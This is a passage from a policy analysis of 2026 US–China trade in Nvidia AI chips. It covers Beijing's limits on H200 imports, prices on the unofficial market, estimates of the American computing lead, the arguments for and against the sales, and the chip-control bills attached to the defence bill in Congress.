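| TPP | 15,832 | Below 4,800, inferred |
| TPP per dollar | 0.59 | Below 0.42 |
| Memory | 141 GB of HBM | 84 GB of GDDR7, a type made for graphics cards |
| Memory per $1,000 | 5.2 GB | 7.4 GB |

The H200 would therefore provide at least 39% more processing power per dollar than the other Nvidia card, but less memory per dollar. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 950PR is also more powerful than that card, with a TPP of about 8,000, at least two-thirds higher. It provides more processing power per dollar too, even at its highest reported price. If Chinese companies still wanted millions of that Nvidia card, the likely reasons are Nvidia's software and Huawei's inability to make enough chips.

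ByteDance and other companies found in early tests that they could train small AI models by linking many of the cards, according to a South Korean article that cites The Information (정, *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*, 2026). This costs more in electricity and upkeep than using fewer, faster chips. Weimob, a smaller company that provides software for online shops, plans to buy about 5,000 cards and rent out the capacity it doesn't need, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

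Beijing seemed more willing to allow imports of this card than of the H200. On 27 September The Information reported that the technology ministry had asked companies how many they wanted and what for, and had told some that it intended to approve the purchases. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). An intention to approve purchases is weak evidence of imports, given how long the H200 was held up after its reported approval in January.

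In any case, Nvidia could not make enough cards. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. For an order of three million, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, with the processing power of at most 45,000 to 90,000 H200s. In November, Bloomberg's sources said Nvidia would deliver only tens of thousands of cards, roughly 1% of the orders, over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. The card can't have added much to China's computing power in 2026.

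It could matter much more later. The Information reported in December that Nvidia planned to make six million over the next one to two years. Together they would have the processing power of up to 1.8 million H200s, though many would presumably go to customers outside China.

The orders are a poor measure of demand. Reuters put the total from China at more than six million in October, and The Information put it at more than ten million by early December. At $11,000 each, ten million cards would cost $110 billion, while ByteDance's whole AI budget for 2026 was about $23 billion. As with the H200, customers expected rationing, so they had a reason to ask for more than they needed. The successful tests may also have created some real new demand.

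### Prices on the unofficial market

One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, or roughly $110,000. Nvidia had planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight, about a quarter of the unofficial server price.

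The two prices are for slightly different things, because a complete server also contains ordinary processors, memory, storage and a power supply. If those parts cost 1 million yuan (an invented figure), the eight H200s would account for the other 5 million, still more than three times the planned price. Buyers may also have paid less than 6 million yuan, which was an asking price.

The same person said servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Downing's headline gives a similar unofficial price of $2.8 million for a system with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip.

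Import approval was therefore worth a lot of money. A company buying 10,000 H200s would pay about 1.9 billion yuan at the official price and about 6.3 billion on the unofficial market, after subtracting 1 million yuan per server for the other parts. Some 600,000 H200s were in storage across the border in Hong Kong. The large price gap is strong evidence that Beijing's limits were keeping out chips that companies wanted and could pay for.

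But Beijing was probably only one cause of the price rise. Nvidia could not meet demand anywhere in the world, and memory had become much more expensive. Tighter checks on unofficial sellers could also have pushed up prices.

The number of unofficial H200s is much less certain. Reuters' sources spoke only of "small quantities", and IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of the year could include many of them or almost none.

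At 750,000 yuan per chip, 100,000 H200s would cost 75 billion yuan, nearly half of ByteDance's AI budget for the year. Few companies could afford that many, so by the autumn, sales of tens of thousands of chips a year seem more likely than hundreds of thousands. Purchases may have been larger earlier in the year, when prices were presumably lower.

### How much difference did the limits make?

The table converts each source into an equivalent number of H200s by processing power, except for the rented chips, which it converts by price. The figures cover different periods, so they can't be added to get a total for 2026.

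| Source | H200 equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | About 440,000 | Megaspeed's reported deals only, at $27,000 per chip |
| RTX Pro 5500, first deliveries | Under 20,000 | 1% of about 6.4 million cards |
| Unofficial H200s | Perhaps tens of thousands | Guess based on the price |
| Official H200s on the mainland | 30,000 to 60,000 | Press reports |
| Huawei's expected production in 2026 | 670,000 to 890,000 | Epoch AI's estimate, converted |
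| H200s stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Reuters |

Huawei's production and the official H200s together come to between 700,000 and 950,000 chips. If the chips in Hong Kong had also entered the mainland, they would have increased this new supply by about 63% to 86%, or by about 43% to 53% if 440,000 rented chips are counted in the supply. The true percentage would probably have been lower still, because these totals leave out Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers, and other companies that rented out Nvidia chips.

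The effect on the work Chinese companies could do during 2026 was smaller, because they still had all the chips they had bought in earlier years. Most of the chips in Hong Kong seem to have arrived after mid-July, so they could have run for only a few months of 2026. If they stay in storage, the effect will be greater in 2027. The US government shares responsibility for the effect in early 2026, when its own licences were slow to arrive.

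The limits moved less demand away from Nvidia than its small H200 sales suggest. The three companies' RTX Pro 5500 orders were worth more than six times what 200,000 H200s would have cost, and Megaspeed's customers were also using Nvidia hardware. Developers who rent Nvidia chips or link its desktop cards together keep writing software for CUDA. These alternatives therefore reduced one of the main benefits Beijing could expect from a limit, which was moving developers away from CUDA.

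In early December Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance would spend part of next year's budget for Nvidia chips and computing services on Chinese chips instead, according to 정's article. By then Beijing had been discouraging Nvidia purchases for more than a year, but the American rule on renting was only about two weeks old. This timing suggests that losing access to rented chips may have influenced the companies more than the import limits did. They may struggle to switch quickly, because Huawei was already restricting sales abroad to serve customers in China. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that the company was having trouble meeting demand at home.

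## What did the limits mean for the American debate over selling the chips?

Both sides of the American debate expected China to buy H200s in large numbers. Supporters of the sales hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while opponents feared that the United States would lose much of its lead in computing power. Beijing let in so few chips in 2026 that neither happened. This weakened the case for selling more than the case against, because the case for selling depends on a large share of the Chinese market, while even a modest number of chips could help a few leading developers. In early December, congressional leaders were preparing to use the annual defence bill to give Congress a say over H200 licences.

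### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also argued that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Selling China limited numbers of an older chip is compatible with both principles.

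Supporters of the sales expect developers who train on H200s to keep writing software for CUDA and buying from Nvidia instead of Huawei. They add that revenue from China helps pay for Nvidia's research. Within the administration, David Sacks argued that the exports would weaken Chinese competitors, and Jeffrey Kessler argued that they would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

Supporters also argue that export controls help Huawei. ITIF wrote in December 2025 that the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted", because Beijing would rather have its companies buy Chinese chips, even inferior ones. It added that selling the H200 would not give away America's main advantage, since Nvidia had already moved on to Blackwell and planned to release its next generation, Rubin, in 2026. A year later, Huang also warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected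 market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

*Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, opposes any further expansion of controls. It argues that they have led China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips, and that Washington now also uses the controls to raise revenue and gain leverage in trade talks.

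### The case against

McGuire argues that chip controls are the only American policy that can slow China's progress in AI. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, he writes that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. A developer can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He estimates that exporting three million H200s in a year would at least triple the computing power China could add domestically that year. Chinese companies might then have enough chips to build data centres around the world and compete with American cloud providers.

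In the same collection, Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, focuses on the military. Many American commanders believe that Xi Jinping wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, so military competition could peak long before the commercial race ends. Horowitz cites research showing that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia chips.

Members of both parties in Congress oppose the sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called advanced AI chips "foundational to economic growth and military power", according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Huang at the December hearing of risking national security to increase profits, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia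 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). EconoTimes reported that Dario Amodei also opposes selling China powerful chips. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers.

Washington's January rule capped exports but did not satisfy opponents of the sales. The security think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that the cap would still allow almost 900,000 H200s or equivalent chips, more than twice the number it said Chinese factories were expected to make that year. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* concluded that even this number would "dramatically improve China's capabilities".

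The two sides disagree partly about quantity. The Carnegie Endowment argued in December 2025 that the main question was whether the United States sold China a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which Washington would allow sales only of chips no better than the best ones widely available from Chinese makers, and would limit how many China could accumulate. The H200 would probably exceed the performance limit, because it has about twice the processing speed of Huawei's newest chips.

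### How much could the sales have reduced the American lead?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated how much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 the United States and China would each obtain. With no American exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much as China at 8-bit precision. If American developers made full use of Blackwell's faster 4-bit calculations, it would get 49 times as much. These figures exclude chips that either country already had.

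IFP then modelled nine scenarios with H200 exports. It made four main assumptions:

- Chinese buyers would spend as much as they would have spent on a Blackwell chip, but get only 70% as much computing power for their money.
- The Chinese government would contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies.
- China would continue to smuggle in some Blackwell chips.
- In scenarios where chip production could not expand, making H200s for China would mean making fewer Blackwells for the United States and its allies.

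If Washington set no limit on quantity, the American advantage would fall to between 1.3 and 4.0 times at 8-bit precision, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times with full use of 4-bit calculations. The study's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2, not 1.3. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knew how many chips China would buy. IFP's earlier study of Blackwell exports found that an advantage of 31 times would shrink to less than four, and that China would move slightly ahead in the most extreme case.

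IFP did not model a Chinese limit, but a rough calculation can show its effect. The CNAS comparison implies that Chinese factories would make at most about 450,000 H200 equivalents in 2026. If the United States obtained 21 times as much, it would have 9.45 million. The lead is then:

American lead = 9.45 million ÷ (Chinese production + imported H200s)

The last column replaces the figure for Chinese production with Epoch AI's higher estimate, which puts Huawei's output alone at about 880,000.

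| H200s entering China | Lead if China makes 450,000 | Lead if China makes 880,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 times | 10.7 times |
| 60,000, the top of the range for mainland deliveries | 18.5 times | 10.1 times |
| 200,000, the ceiling reported in July | 14.5 times | 8.8 times |
| 600,000, the reported stock in Hong Kong | 9.0 times | 6.4 times |
| 2 million, the reported orders | 3.9 times | 3.3 times |

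The calculation leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and any loss of Blackwell production. Still, it gives a lead of 3.9 times for two million H200s, close to IFP's 4.0 for the scenario with the smallest effect. The 60,000 H200s matter much less than the uncertainty about how many chips China made itself.

### What the limits did to the case against

Licensed H200s did not produce the large increase in Chinese computing power that opponents of the sales had feared. In December 2025, IFP predicted that Beijing would protect its chipmakers whatever Washington did. But IFP still expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in large numbers, since China had no competing chip and had not restricted the H200. Horowitz was more cautious and noted early reports that China might reject the offer.

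Opponents can reply that a small number of chips matters more if they all go to the best developers. MERICS noted that Beijing let only a few builders of leading models buy H200s. In July Beijing considered allowing up to 200,000, which would have been enough for a very large cluster. In June 2025 the American company xAI's Colossus, then one of the world's largest AI installations, had 200,000 Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 30,000 Blackwell chips, according to IFP. Several Chinese companies reportedly received roughly 10,000 H200s each, which are useful for research and for training smaller models but amount to only about a twentieth of the Hopper chips in Colossus.

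They can also point out that Beijing, not Washington, kept the numbers down. BIS had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, and Beijing could let in the stock in Hong Kong whenever it chose. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* calls the American rule "strategically incoherent and unenforceable", and CNAS considers the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". If they are right, the main protection against a large transfer of computing power in 2026 was a Chinese policy that Beijing could change at any time.

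By December, senators were also concerned about other ways Chinese companies could get computing power. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, opened the hearing by talking about smuggling, intermediaries and remote access to chips in Southeast Asia. Beijing's import limits may have encouraged companies to rent chips abroad.

### What the limits did to the case for

Supporters of the sales were right that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, but selling the H200 did not stop Beijing from pursuing that goal. Once Washington lifted its ban, Beijing limited purchases. Chinese policy was already creating the protected market for Huawei that Huang warned about, even while American sales were legal. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another of the CFR experts, had argued in December 2025 that China did not want to depend permanently on foreign technology and bought it to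 learn how to replace it.

The sales can't have taken much revenue from Huawei either, because Huawei was already struggling to meet demand, as IFP had expected before the sales began. They probably did little to fund Nvidia's research, since Nvidia's disclosed sales of licensed Hopper chips to China came to less than $3.3 billion, about 3% of its data-centre revenue from a single quarter.

Kessler used the small sales numbers to defend the administration before Congress in July, Quaggin reported. The defence is awkward because sales that small address the fear that China is gaining too much computing power, but they also can't keep the country dependent on American technology.

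Supporters of the sales can reasonably reply that their policy never had a fair test. CSIS attributes the low shipments to restrictions by both governments, and the American terms included slow licensing and a 25% tariff. Chinese companies might have bought many more H200s in the spring if Washington had moved faster, although Beijing was also holding up purchases at the time.

The other is that rationed chips can still maintain some dependence if the right companies get them. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek have some of China's best AI programmers, and working in CUDA takes time they could spend improving Huawei's software. IFP considered a version of this argument in a footnote and replied that Beijing could make leading developers work with Huawei anyway, as it had already done with DeepSeek, and that better software would be of little use if Huawei could not make enough chips. The three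 companies also had other ways to use Nvidia hardware, so the H200 probably made little difference to which software they wrote.

Beijing's July plan would have improved China's best models while reserving inference for Chinese suppliers. Both effects would have been bad for Washington, but the plan's small size would have limited the harm.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had tried to restrict these sales before Trump approved the H200. The GAIN AI Act of 2025, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. It passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The January rule later adopted the bill's main principles, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI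 OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump's announcement, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) reports that the bill would give two congressional committees 30 days to review H200 licences and potentially block them, and that Sacks opposed it. Mast's committee approved the bill on 21 January. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) compares the review to the one for arms sales. Under that procedure, Congress must pass a joint resolution to stop a sale, and the president can veto the resolution.

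In July, senators put the act and two related bills into their version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. *Tech* (2026), a news item that Banks' office reposted, reported that the senators had shortened the proposed ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months. China condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

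| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment in China, including from the Dutch company ASML |

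The first bill would not ban the H200, but it would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress, before approving a licence for chips of its class, that the export would not reduce American supply, break the rules on users or give unauthorised people remote access. The third bill could slow China's own chip production, making the H200 harder for China to replace.

Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the provisions would harm the American chip industry.

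By then a scandal had made the bills more likely to pass. Reports emerged that Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspected of spying for China. He told the Senate that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that agreement was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

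On 3 December Scott agreed to attach all three bills to the final defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval the bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Both chambers still had to pass the final text, and the president had to sign it. The House had passed its own version of the defence bill in July by only four votes (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). But Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures had a good chance of becoming law.

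Their effect on the H200 would depend partly on Beijing. A power to block licences would change little while China is refusing most of the chips, but it would matter if China asked for hundreds of thousands. It probably would not affect the H200s already in Hong Kong if they left the United States under existing licences.
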